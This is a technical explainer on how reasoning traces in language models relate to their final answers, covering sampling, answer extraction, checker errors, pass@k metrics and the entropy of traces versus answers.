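# Reasoning Steps and Final Answers in Language Models

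## What a reasoning trace is and how it differs from the answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes intermediate text before it states an answer. Researchers call this text a reasoning trace or a chain of thought. The final answer is the short result at the end, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. The trace is usually much longer than the answer. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its smaller model wrote an average of more than 20,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of trace per problem on the AIME, an American school mathematics contest in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Most training and testing of reasoning models checks only the final answer, so it is important to know how much can be inferred about the trace from the answer.

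### Tokens, sampling and temperature

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. The gpt-oss models have a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, each with its own number. Several digits can share one token, which is awkward for arithmetic. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) put spaces between the digits of their addition problems so that each digit would be a separate token.

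Given the text so far, the network computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The program appends that token and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the program draws a token that means "stop".

A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. If token i has score sᵢ, then

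p(i) = exp(sᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / T)

Suppose the model is choosing among three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The first rises to 87% at T = 0.5 and falls to 51% at T = 2. As T approaches 0, the top-scoring token takes all the probability and the model writes the same text every time, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the same question can produce a different trace on each run. Developers often want that variety during training, up to a point. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which presents the Chinese company's reasoning model, describes sampling at T = 1 in the first stage of reinforcement learning and at 0.7 in the second, where higher temperatures made the text incoherent.

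### One problem from prompt to answer

A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many does it have? Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave a model this problem with two different prompts. One prompt included a similar problem as an example, with only its answer, and the model replied 27. The other included the same example with its solution written out, and the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

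A present-day reasoning model needs no example in the prompt. Given the question, it begins its output with a marker that opens the thinking. Then it might write "They had 23 and used 20, so 23 − 20 =". Nearly all of the probability for the next token should now be on "3". Once the program has drawn that 3, it becomes part of the input for everything that follows, and the model can go on to "3 + 6 = 9". The model could then check the sum or consider another reading of the question. If the program draws the end-of-thinking marker instead, the trace ends and the model writes its reply, perhaps "The cafeteria has 9 apples." A grading program uses a parsing rule to extract the 9 from the reply and compares it with the reference answer.

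A reply can contain steps of its own, so it is not the same as the final answer. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of developer documentation for the company's Claude models, gives an example in which the model finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. In the displayed thinking, the model does three divisions and gets 21. In the reply, it starts over and explains the method to the user. The model wrote this explanation after writing 21 in its trace, so a reader would be wrong to take it for the original working.

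### How systems mark the border

DeepSeek's researchers used a template to instruct DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1, to put its reasoning between a pair of "think" tags and its answer between a second pair of tags. For mathematics problems, they also required the result in a fixed format, such as inside a box, so that a program could find it.

The gpt-oss models use named channels. Text in the "analysis" channel is trace, and text in the "final" channel is for the user. A guide to the format by OpenAI (2025) lists the 36 token numbers of a complete output for the question of what 2 + 2 is. The first three tokens open the analysis channel. The next 18 are the trace: a restatement of the question, a remark that it is simple arithmetic, and a note to provide the answer. The next six separate the trace from the answer by closing the message, opening a new one from the assistant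 and naming the final channel. The next eight are the answer, "2 + 2 = 4.", and the last one means stop. The digit 2 has the same token number, 17, in both the trace and the answer.

The trace and the reply form one list because the same network generates both, along with the marker between them, one token at a time from the same vocabulary. The process doesn't change at the marker. Anthropic describes a thinking block as generated content, like the text that follows it. In *What Is Reasoning*, a programmer's account of these formats, Ronacher (2026) calls the destination of reasoning tokens a learned convention, and some unusual cases support this. With thinking turned off, some older models wrote their reasoning into a command-line tool and sent it to a destination that discards whatever it receives. DwarfStar, a program that runs DeepSeek models, turns thinking off by inserting the closing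 tag before the model has written anything, which makes a reply the most likely continuation.

Developers do, however, treat the trace and the answer differently. OpenAI warns that it did not train gpt-oss's trace to the safety standards of its final messages. It also tells developers to delete old traces once the model has replied, so that on the next turn the model receives its earlier answers without the reasoning behind them. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the GPT-5.6 models carry available reasoning forward from earlier turns by default, while their predecessors did not.

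### Why writing steps adds computation

A language model is a stack of layers, 24 in gpt-oss-20b and 36 in gpt-oss-120b. The network passes its input through the stack once to produce each token, so there is a fixed limit on how many operations it can perform in sequence per token, however hard the question is. Nye and colleagues attributed language models' poor performance on long addition and on predicting a program's output at least partly to this limit.

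A longer prompt does little to lift the limit, because the network processes prompt tokens in parallel, so extra tokens make the computation wider but no deeper. Tokens the model writes can make it deeper, because each one is computed from the output of the last layer and then fed back into the first. After n written tokens, the longest possible chain of operations runs through (n + 1) × L layers, where L is the number of layers in the network. For a network with 24 layers, the chain is 24 layers long without a trace and can reach about 480,000 with a trace of 20,000 tokens. This is an upper bound, and much of the chain may not do useful work.

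Each token passes very little information to the next step, since one choice among 201,088 tokens carries at most 17.6 bits. The network can also look back at its internal values for earlier tokens, but *State over Tokens*, by Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, points out that the written text fully determines those values. The paper compares the model to a person at a whiteboard whose memory resets every ten seconds and who may add one word before each reset. Asked for the ninth Fibonacci number, this person writes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 21, 34. The board holds the results needed for the next step, but not the mental additions that produced them. The person could even add 10 to every number when writing it and subtract 10 when reading it. The method would still work, though the board would look wrong to a visitor. On this account, a trace is primarily working memory, and it may or may not also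 be a fair description of the computation.

Experiments support the idea that written steps help, with some limits. Nye and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters to add numbers of one to eight digits. The models that learned to write out the carries could also add numbers of nine and ten digits, and larger models did this better. The models without written steps failed completely on these longer sums. Written steps also raised a fine-tuned model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. But when the researchers trained on only 374 real programming problems, the model that predicted outputs directly got 10% right and the one that wrote out each step got 5%. Learning to write useful steps took more data.

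Wei and colleagues checked whether length alone could explain the benefit. They had models write a row of dots before answering, with one dot for each character in the equation for the problem. Accuracy was about the same as with no steps, and it was also about the same when the model wrote its reasoning after the answer. Both results fit the account above. The dots are the same whatever the network has computed so far, so they carry no intermediate result to the next pass, and reasoning written after the answer comes too late to affect it. The models in this 2022 test hadn't been trained to use dots, so the result doesn't rule out that another model could.

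Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, give the two usual explanations for why writing out steps helps a model, which are that more tokens allow more computation and that steps break a hard problem into easier ones. They add that researchers still don't understand the precise mechanisms well. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a scratchpad serves as memory by keeping intermediate results available for later steps, but does not check that one step follows from another.

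### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In 2021, Nye and colleagues taught models to write out steps in what they called a "scratchpad", mostly by training them on worked solutions. A year later, Wei and colleagues showed that a large enough model would write out steps when given eight worked examples in the prompt. This raised the accuracy of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 17.9% to 56.9% on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. Models much below 100 billion parameters gained nothing; they wrote fluent steps that made no sense.

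Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" after the question. With one of OpenAI's GPT-3 models, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K and from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems. Their method used two prompts. The first got the model to write out its reasoning, and the second repeated the question and the reasoning, ending with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" for the model to complete.

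The steps in these experiments came from a prompt. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning to train the chain of thought of o1, announced in September 2024. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model. In January 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 and published its training method. To train R1-Zero, DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and adherence to the tag format, but did not score the content of the reasoning. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its outputs grew steadily longer.

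Traces are now routine and can be very long. Bachmann and colleagues write that reasoning models regularly need 128,000 tokens for a difficult mathematics question. Developers can no longer switch reasoning off on several recent models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, although Claude may skip it for simple requests.

Few users of these commercial models ever see the trace. OpenAI chose to show o1's users a model-written summary instead, citing user experience, competition and the wish to keep an unaltered trace for monitoring. Its current API doesn't return the reasoning tokens either, though it charges for them. No setting in Claude returns the raw trace. A second model summarizes it, and the newest versions omit the summary unless a developer requests it. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes an encrypted record of the reasoning with an optional summary, and elsewhere Google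 calls such summaries "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts". The text under a "thinking" label in a chat window is therefore usually a summary, separate from both the trace and the answer. Researchers who want to study raw traces mostly use models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-R1, gpt-oss or Alibaba's Qwen series. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read its full trace, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* advises developers against showing it to end users.

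### Two ways to write the relation down

Let x be the prompt, z the trace and a the final answer. Since the model draws the trace token by token, the probability of a whole trace is a product:

p(z | x) = p(z₁ | x) × p(z₂ | x, z₁) × … × p(zₙ | x, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

One convention treats the answer as a further draw that comes after the trace:

p(z, a | x) = p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

Bachmann and colleagues use this convention with different letters, and for simplicity they let the answer be a single token. It also suits the two prompts of Kojima and colleagues, where the model first produces z and then produces an answer given x and z. It is the natural choice for any experiment that interrupts a trace and asks for an immediate answer.

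The other convention takes the model's whole output as one string and reads the answer off it with a fixed rule, the extraction function f:

a = f(z)

Here z must include both the trace and the reply. All the randomness is in z, so the complete output determines the answer. This matches the training procedure in *DeepSeek-R1*, which samples complete outputs and uses a program to check the result in each.

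An example with invented numbers shows that the two conventions give the same probability. Suppose a model produces one of three traces for the cafeteria problem. With probability 0.7 it works the problem correctly, and the reply is always 9. With probability 0.2 it adds the 20 apples instead of subtracting them, and the reply is always 49. With probability 0.1 the trace breaks off after 23 − 20 = 3, and the reply is then 9 in 60% of cases and 3 in 40%. Under the first convention, the probability of answering 9 is 0.7 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.76. Under the second, there are four possible outputs, because the broken-off trace can continue in two ways, and their probabilities are 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.04. The rule f maps the first and third outputs to 9, so the probability is again 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76.

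The two conventions always agree when z in a = f(z) stands for the entire output, but they can differ when z stands for the trace alone. Writing the answer as a function of the trace alone is exact only when p(a | x, z) equals 1 for one answer and 0 for all others. Greedy decoding of the reply guarantees this. Without it, the condition very nearly holds when the trace has already stated its result and the reply just copies it. It fails when the trace hits its length limit or stops with two candidates still open, because the reply is then still partly a matter of chance and f has no single answer to return.

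## How a final answer is extracted and scored

In practice, the extraction function f is a short program. A second program, the checker or verifier, compares the extracted answer with the reference answer and gives a score, normally 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. Errors in either step can cause a correct answer to score 0, because the model wrote it in an unexpected place or form, or a wrong answer to score 1.

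### From output to score

In *More Accurate or More Efficient?*, Powers, Seum and Slhoub (2026) use a typical pipeline to test small models on school and university mathematics. They instruct the model to write its final answer after a fixed marker, and their program extracts the text after it. If the marker is missing, the program tries fallback rules that search for boxed expressions, numbers, symbolic expressions and concluding phrases. It then normalises the result by removing differences in spacing, punctuation, units and typesetting commands, and compares it with the reference answer. Each output is classed as correct, wrong, an extraction failure (text with no usable answer) or a hard failure (the model crashed, timed out or returned nothing). Both kinds of failure count as incorrect in the accuracy figure.

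For GSM8K, *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) extracts answers with a program that tries four rules in order: a number after four hash signs, a boxed number, a number after the words "the answer is", and the last standalone number. Fewer than 0.1% of outputs matched none of them. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, most extraction failures occurred because models never wrote the required box, and few came from trouble parsing the mathematics.

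A rule that nearly always returns a number may return one that isn't the model's answer. If a model ends the cafeteria problem with "So there are 9 apples, down from 23," the last-number rule returns 23 instead of 9. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) measured how much the choice of rule matters by generating one set of GSM8K outputs with the small model Qwen3-8B and scoring the same outputs with three rules. Accuracy was 90.37% with the last number, 87.87% with the number after the hash signs, and 54.59% with a looser rule based on phrases and equals signs.

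The scoring program then compares the extracted answer with the reference. If the reference is 8/5 and the model wrote 1.6, a program that compares strings will reject a correct answer. A numeric check converts 8/5 to 1.6 and accepts it. For answers with roots or variables, a symbolic check parses both answers into expressions and tests whether their difference simplifies to zero, as it does for √8 and 2√2. Math-Verify, an open-source library from Hugging Face, is widely used to check mathematical equivalence. Rounded decimals also need a tolerance. If the reference is 1/3 and the checker allows a relative error of one part in 10,000, then 0.33333 passes and 0.333 fails.

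In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four such checkers by rewriting correct answers without changing their meaning, so every rejection was an error. The most lenient checker accepted 95.2% of the rewrites and the strictest 53.8%. Two of the four were the same library, Math-Verify, with different settings, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Difficult mathematics rarely caused the failures. With Math-Verify's default settings, 93.0% of the failures involved spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer. A checker that only tidies up strings rejected 25.4% of rewrites between fractions and decimals, as in the 8/5 case. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages can't be read as points lost on a benchmark.

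Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong answers. It compared numbers with a relative tolerance of one part in 10,000, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, and none when the reference was smaller. This fault is harmless on the AIME, where no answer exceeds 999, but not on word problems about populations or prices.

### Rule-based checkers and model-based judges

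The alternative to hand-written rules is to give a second language model the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and ask whether the two answers agree. Precision and recall are useful for comparing the methods. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are correct, and recall is the share of correct answers that the checker accepts.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured the precision and recall of three rule-based checkers on mathematics, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard after comparing a sample of them with human judgments. Precision was above 99%, but recall averaged 86% and fell to 78% on the hardest dataset. Recall was also lower for stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers. A checker that was good enough for one model may therefore undercount the correct answers of a stronger one.

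Language-model judges grade answers with varied wording more accurately than pattern matching does. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compares several graders on answers from 36 models across 15 tasks. The reference labels came from a larger model, which agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. On MATH, a pipeline of pattern matching and Math-Verify agreed with the labels on 73.3% of answers, while a 14-billion-parameter Qwen judge agreed on 93.6%. A small classifier trained to grade answers did equally well. The pattern-matching pipeline also distorted the models' rankings. On multiple-choice questions, it lowered Qwen3-32B's measured accuracy by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places out of 36, mostly because the extracted text did not exactly match the reference answer.

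The gap is wider outside mathematics. *General-Reasoner* (2025) tested two checkers on 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct. A checker based on Math-Verify accepted only 22.2% of them, while a model trained to verify answers accepted 78.7%. Lists and free text caused the most disagreement. Because the sample contained only answers that Gemini had accepted, these figures don't measure how often either checker accepts wrong answers.

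Language-model judges tend to be weak at rejecting wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors. In one comparison it cites, on a 500-problem subset of MATH, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language-model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Some older judges would approve a response consisting of a single colon. When such symbols or stock openings replaced answers, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted them 80.6% of the time on average, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. The pattern has exceptions, such as a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

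Judges are also weak at arithmetic. Feng, An and colleagues (2025) found in *CoSineVerifier* that miscalculation was the most common cause of errors in existing verification methods. They trained a small judge to call a Python interpreter and a unit converter. On a hard set of verification problems, the judge was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 84.6% for GPT-4o without tools.

Huang and colleagues combined the two methods by running the rules first and asking a model to reconsider only the answers the rules rejected. This raised recall by about 3 points and kept precision above 98%. The arrangement seems sensible for short numerical answers, since rules rarely accept wrong answers and the model checks only the doubtful cases. For physics or engineering answers written in words, there is often no practical set of rules to start from.

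Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% turned out to be correct. That figure is the share of rejections that were mistaken. The share of correct answers that the checker rejects can be much smaller. For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the checker rejects 60 of those along with the 100 wrong answers, 37.5% of the rejections are mistaken, but only 6.7% of the correct answers are rejected.

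Even a perfect comparison can mark a correct answer wrong if the reference answer is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an expert review of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many fields. The experts confirmed 668 items, revised 1,143 and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised set, and 30 to 40 points higher on the items whose question or reference answer had been faulty.

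### Outputs with no clear answer

The simplest failure is an output that reaches the token limit before the answer. Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test problems with thinking off and changed only the maximum number of tokens it could write:

| Token limit | Accuracy | Outputs cut off |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
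| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

With thinking turned on and a limit of 256 tokens, the model used every token on its reasoning trace and wrote no reply. Its accuracy was still 8.4%, presumably because the extractor found some correct numbers in the unfinished reasoning.

Benchmark designers differ on whether such numbers should count. *PetriBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about systems that change step by step, gives a cut-off output credit if the program can still parse a correct answer from it. Its fallback rule takes the last standalone integer. If the trace for the cafeteria problem stopped after "23 − 20 = 3", this rule would return 3, and the output would count as wrong rather than missing. If a reference answer happened to equal an intermediate result, the rule would give credit for a problem the model had not finished.

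Some outputs contain several candidate answers. A model may box a result, then revise it and box another, or box the same result at the end of its trace and again in its reply. Extraction programs commonly take the last box. The extraction rule should match the prompt, but sometimes it doesn't. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test whose prompt requires a severity code on the last line, while its extraction program takes the last such code anywhere in the response. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the outputs in which at least one of them found a code.

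In another test covered by the same audit, the program reads only the final line, so a model that identifies the right attack techniques in its reasoning but leaves them out of that line gets no credit. A model also gets no credit when its trace contains the correct value but its reply ends with a wrong one. This rule is strict but hard to avoid, because a long trace may mention dozens of candidates, and a grader that accepted a correct value anywhere would reward a model for listing them.

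In a multiple-choice test, a model may calculate 45 when the options are 40, 42, 44 and 48, which leaves no valid letter to extract. For MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with up to ten options per question, the standard program falls back on the last isolated capital letter from A to J. That range includes the English words "A" and "I", so the program extracts option I from a reply that ends "I cannot find a match". *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, replaces this fallback with a longer excerpt of the reply, but picks a random option when a model gives no answer. With ten options, this marks an unanswered question correct one time in ten on average. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) instead uses a small language model to extract the letter and lists the valid letters in that model's instructions.

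### Reasoning that someone else stops

A developer can also end a trace on purpose, to save money or meet a deadline. *Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) measured how many tokens four models from late 2025 used on mathematics problems without a limit, then restricted them to 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number. DeepSeek-V3.2 got 17% of the answers right at the 50% limit, but 53% when told to answer without any reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash got 17% right with a tenth of its usual tokens and 67% with no reasoning. Grok 4.1 was less affected, with 83% right at the 10% limit and 97% at the 70% limit.

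Su and colleagues suggest that incomplete reasoning misleads the models. But many of the shortened runs may simply have never reached an answer. The paper doesn't report how many outputs were empty or unparseable, so we can't tell from its figures which explanation is right.

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by stopping the model differently. It interrupts traces at fixed points, closes the thinking section and takes the option the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so every interrupted run has one. Runs that have already finished keep their original answers. On 500 MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% without reasoning, 60.0% after at most 512 tokens, 70.8% after 2,048 and 76.6% after 8,192, close to the 76.8% it reached with full traces. Partial reasoning was clearly better than none in this test. The models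 and questions differ from those in *Broken Chains*, so this result doesn't refute the idea that broken reasoning can mislead a model, but it makes it likely that missing answers caused part of the drop in accuracy there.

Inserting an end-of-thinking marker doesn't always stop a model from reasoning. Koh, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *‹/think› Doesn't Stop Reasoning*, studied two methods that monitor a model's reasoning and insert the marker once its trial answers look confident or consistent. Sometimes the model kept reasoning where its reply should have been, and later wrote a second marker itself. Averaged over five benchmarks, this happened in 22.8% to 33.9% of outputs from QwQ-32B, depending on the method, and in 16.3% to 28.4% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The rate was below 3% for two other models.

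On MATH problems, the researchers found no second marker when the distilled model had ended its own thinking. When the first marker was inserted, a second appeared more often as more reasoning was removed, reaching about 40% when more than nine-tenths was gone. On AIME problems, outputs with a second marker had a median of 4,674 tokens before it and 463 after it. The word "Wait", which these models often write when they reconsider a step, appeared a median of 22 times before the second marker and not at all after it.

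Koh and colleagues reduced this behaviour by making the network attend more strongly to the inserted marker. On the 99 affected MATH outputs, the share with a second marker fell from 100% to 19.2%, but accuracy also fell, from 91.9% to 79.8%, so the extra reasoning had evidently been useful. A measurement of early stopping that counts only the tokens between the thinking markers therefore understates how much the model reasoned. Boxed results also often appeared just before the second marker, so a program that took the first box after the inserted marker could extract an intermediate result.

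### pass@1, pass@k and majority accuracy

Once each output has a score, there are several ways to combine them. Suppose a model answers one question n times and c of the answers are correct. The pass rate, or pass@1, is the probability that a single output is correct, and the estimate is c/n. A second measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k outputs is correct. The usual estimate is

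pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k outputs that contain no correct answer. Majority accuracy uses the answers themselves: a program groups equivalent answers, returns the most common one, and scores 1 if it matches the reference. On a benchmark, researchers average each measure over all the questions.

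Take eight outputs with the answers 42, 42, 17, 17, 17, 9, 5 and 3, where 42 is correct. Then n = 8 and c = 2, and

- pass@1 = 2/8 = 0.25
- pass@4 = 1 − C(6, 4)/C(8, 4) = 1 − 15/70 ≈ 0.79
- pass@8 = 1, because the full group of eight contains a correct answer
- the majority answer is 17, with three votes against two, so the majority vote is wrong.

The formula with combinations is unbiased because any four of eight independent outputs are a fair sample of four. Putting the estimated pass rate of 0.25 into 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ gives 0.68 for k = 4, but this method's results are too low on average when p is estimated from a few outputs. The formula with combinations can still be very noisy. With n = k = 8, it can only return 0 or 1, while a model with a true pass rate of 0.25 has a true pass@8 of 0.90.

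Pass@1 measures how often a single attempt is correct. Pass@k measures how often at least one of k attempts is correct, which is useful when a proof checker, a set of software tests or something similar can pick out the correct one. Majority accuracy measures how often the most common answer across several attempts is correct, so a user can benefit from those attempts without already knowing the answer. It depends on whether the correct answer is more common than each wrong one. The three metrics can rank models differently. If the correct answer is 42 and a model gives it in three of eight attempts, with five different wrong answers in the rest, its pass@1 is only 0.375, but 42 still wins the vote.

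A high pass@k can result from guessing when a question has few possible answers. Random guessing among four options gives a pass@8 of 0.90, while on the AIME, which has a thousand possible answers, it gives a pass@8 of under 0.01. Pass@k also depends on temperature. Under greedy decoding, all k outputs are the same, so pass@k equals pass@1.

Grading errors affect the measures unequally. If the checker rejects one of the two 42s because of a trailing full stop, pass@1 falls to 0.125 and pass@4 to 0.50, but pass@8 stays at 1. If the program treats "17.0" and "17" as different answers, a single answer written as "17.0" turns the vote into a tie. Wrongly accepted answers distort pass@k most when k is large. With a 1% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a model that never solves a problem would have a pass@100 of 0.63 if the errors were independent. Checker errors usually aren't independent,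 and one study in Gupta and Joshi's review found a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on outputs for the same question.

A score is hard to interpret without the token limit and the share of outputs that gave no answer. Two models could both score 60% if one answers every question and gets 40% wrong, while the other gets 10% wrong and runs out of tokens on 30%. A higher limit might raise the second model's score to 80% or more without changing the first's. Verma recommends reporting the limit, the distribution of actual lengths, the share of outputs that hit the limit and the stopping conditions, with reasoning and answer tokens counted separately where possible. Gupta and Joshi also ask for the checker's version, settings and error rates, and for pass@k alongside pass@1.

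A low share of unparseable outputs doesn't rule out the format as a cause of wrong answers. Powers and colleagues tested Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, on eighth-grade mathematics and extracted an answer from all but 0.16% of its outputs, but 97.4% of the outputs were wrong. They warn that their shared prompt may not have suited the chat format the model expects, and they did not read the transcripts to check.

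## Why varied reasoning can end in one certain answer

A model that answers the same question eight times will usually write eight different traces, but it may give the same answer every time. In the cafeteria problem, one trace might subtract the 20 apples first (23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9), and another might add the 6 first (23 + 6 = 29, then 29 − 20 = 9). We can calculate how much of the variety in the traces carries over to the answer using entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is.

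### Entropy and how it divides

If a random quantity X takes the value x with probability p(x), its entropy is

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log p(x)

Entropy is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms, and one nat is about 1.44 bits. A certain outcome has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and eight equally likely outcomes have log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With K possible outcomes, entropy is at most log K, which it reaches only when all K are equally likely.

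Let Z be the trace and A the final answer. The conditional entropy H(A|Z) is the entropy that remains in the answer once we know the trace, averaged over traces. We can write the probability of a trace and an answer together in two ways:

p(z, a) = p(z) p(a|z) = p(a) p(z|a)

Taking −log of both products and averaging over all pairs gives

H(Z) + H(A|Z) = H(A) + H(Z|A)

The first section's invented numbers for the cafeteria problem provide a check. Three traces had probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the third broke off early, so its answer was still uncertain. The left side is 1.157 + 0.097 bits and the right side is 0.951 + 0.303 bits, so both equal 1.254 bits.

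When Z stands for the model's whole output and a fixed extraction rule reads the answer off it, nothing about the answer remains uncertain once we know Z. Then H(A|Z) = 0, and

H(Z) = H(A) + H(Z|A)

H(A) is the variety in the answers, and H(Z|A) is the variety among traces that share an answer. Answer entropy therefore cannot exceed trace entropy, but it can be any amount smaller, down to zero.

### Two cases with eight traces

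Suppose a model writes one of eight traces, each with probability 1/8, so the trace entropy H(Z) is 3 bits. If all eight end in 42, the answer entropy H(A) is 0. Knowing the answer doesn't help identify the trace, so H(Z|A) is still 3 bits.

Now suppose that four traces end in 42, two in 40 and two in 44. The answers have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and

H(A) = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ¼ × 2 = 1.5 bits

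Half the time the answer is 42, which leaves four possible traces, or 2 bits. Any other answer leaves two traces, or 1 bit. So H(Z|A) = ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 1.5 bits, and the total is again 3 bits. Measuring only the trace entropy would therefore not distinguish the model that always answers 42 from the one that answers 42 half the time.

### Traces have more room to vary than answers

The probability of a trace is the product of its token probabilities, so its entropy is the sum of the expected token entropies at each position. This sum keeps growing as long as more than one next token is possible.

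*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) reports results for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. The model's outputs averaged 602 tokens, with a mean token entropy of about 0.22 nats. Multiplying the two gives a trace entropy of roughly 134 nats, equivalent to 10⁵⁸ equally likely traces. With only four possible answers, the answer's entropy is at most log 4, or 1.4 nats. About 99% of the trace entropy must therefore come from variation among traces that give the same letter. The estimate is rough, partly because Bahuguna computed token entropy from only the five most likely tokens at each position, but no plausible correction would change the conclusion.

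Questions without fixed options allow more answers, but still few. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) drew large numbers of outputs from two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found, on average, fewer than 50 distinct answers per question, counting mathematically equivalent answers as one. Fifty answers allow an entropy of at most log 50, about 3.9 nats, and the thousand possible answers on the AIME allow at most 6.9. The entropy of a long trace can exceed either limit within the first few dozen tokens.

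### Differences that leave the answer alone

Much of this variety does not change the final answer. The simplest kind is wording. If a trace has ten places where the model is equally likely to use either of two synonyms, it has 1,024 possible versions and 10 bits of entropy, but the reasoning is the same in every version. The order of the steps can also vary, as with the apples, and so can the method. A model can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated division or by factoring both. It can also make a mistake and recover. For instance, it might add the 20 apples to get 43, then reread the question and start again.

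In one study, a model used alternative methods, but most of its correct traces for a typical problem followed the same plan and differed in how they carried it out. In *The Illusion of Diversity*, Fu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which they had trained with different methods. They used 441 problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, on which both versions had produced at least eight correct outputs out of 32. For each problem, they took eight correct traces per version, removed the final answers, and grouped the traces by strategy with a program tuned on the judgments of two mathematically trained annotators. The eight traces fell into an average of 2.31 groups for one version and 2.68 for the other, and the largest group held 68% and 61% of the traces, respectively. On pairs of traces set aside for testing,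 the annotators judged that 12% of those the program matched did not share a strategy.

Detours are common too, especially near the end of a trace. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning*, split MATH-500 traces from a distilled 7-billion-parameter model at points of high token entropy, where words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" were frequent. They then discarded the end of each trace and had the model answer from what remained. Removing the last segment shortened the traces by 26.8% and lowered accuracy only from 92.8% to 92.6%. Removing the last four shortened them by 67.4% and lowered accuracy by 8.6 points. In the final segment, the model usually re-examined its result without changing it, but some of the earlier segments did affect the answer.

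### Where token entropy is concentrated

Uncertainty about the next token is very uneven along a trace. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B generated on AIME problems at temperature 1. At 50.64% of positions the entropy was below 0.01 nats, so the next token was practically fixed. Only 20% of positions had an entropy above 0.672 nats, slightly less than that of a fair coin. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 45.9 million tokens from distilled models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, where the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy.

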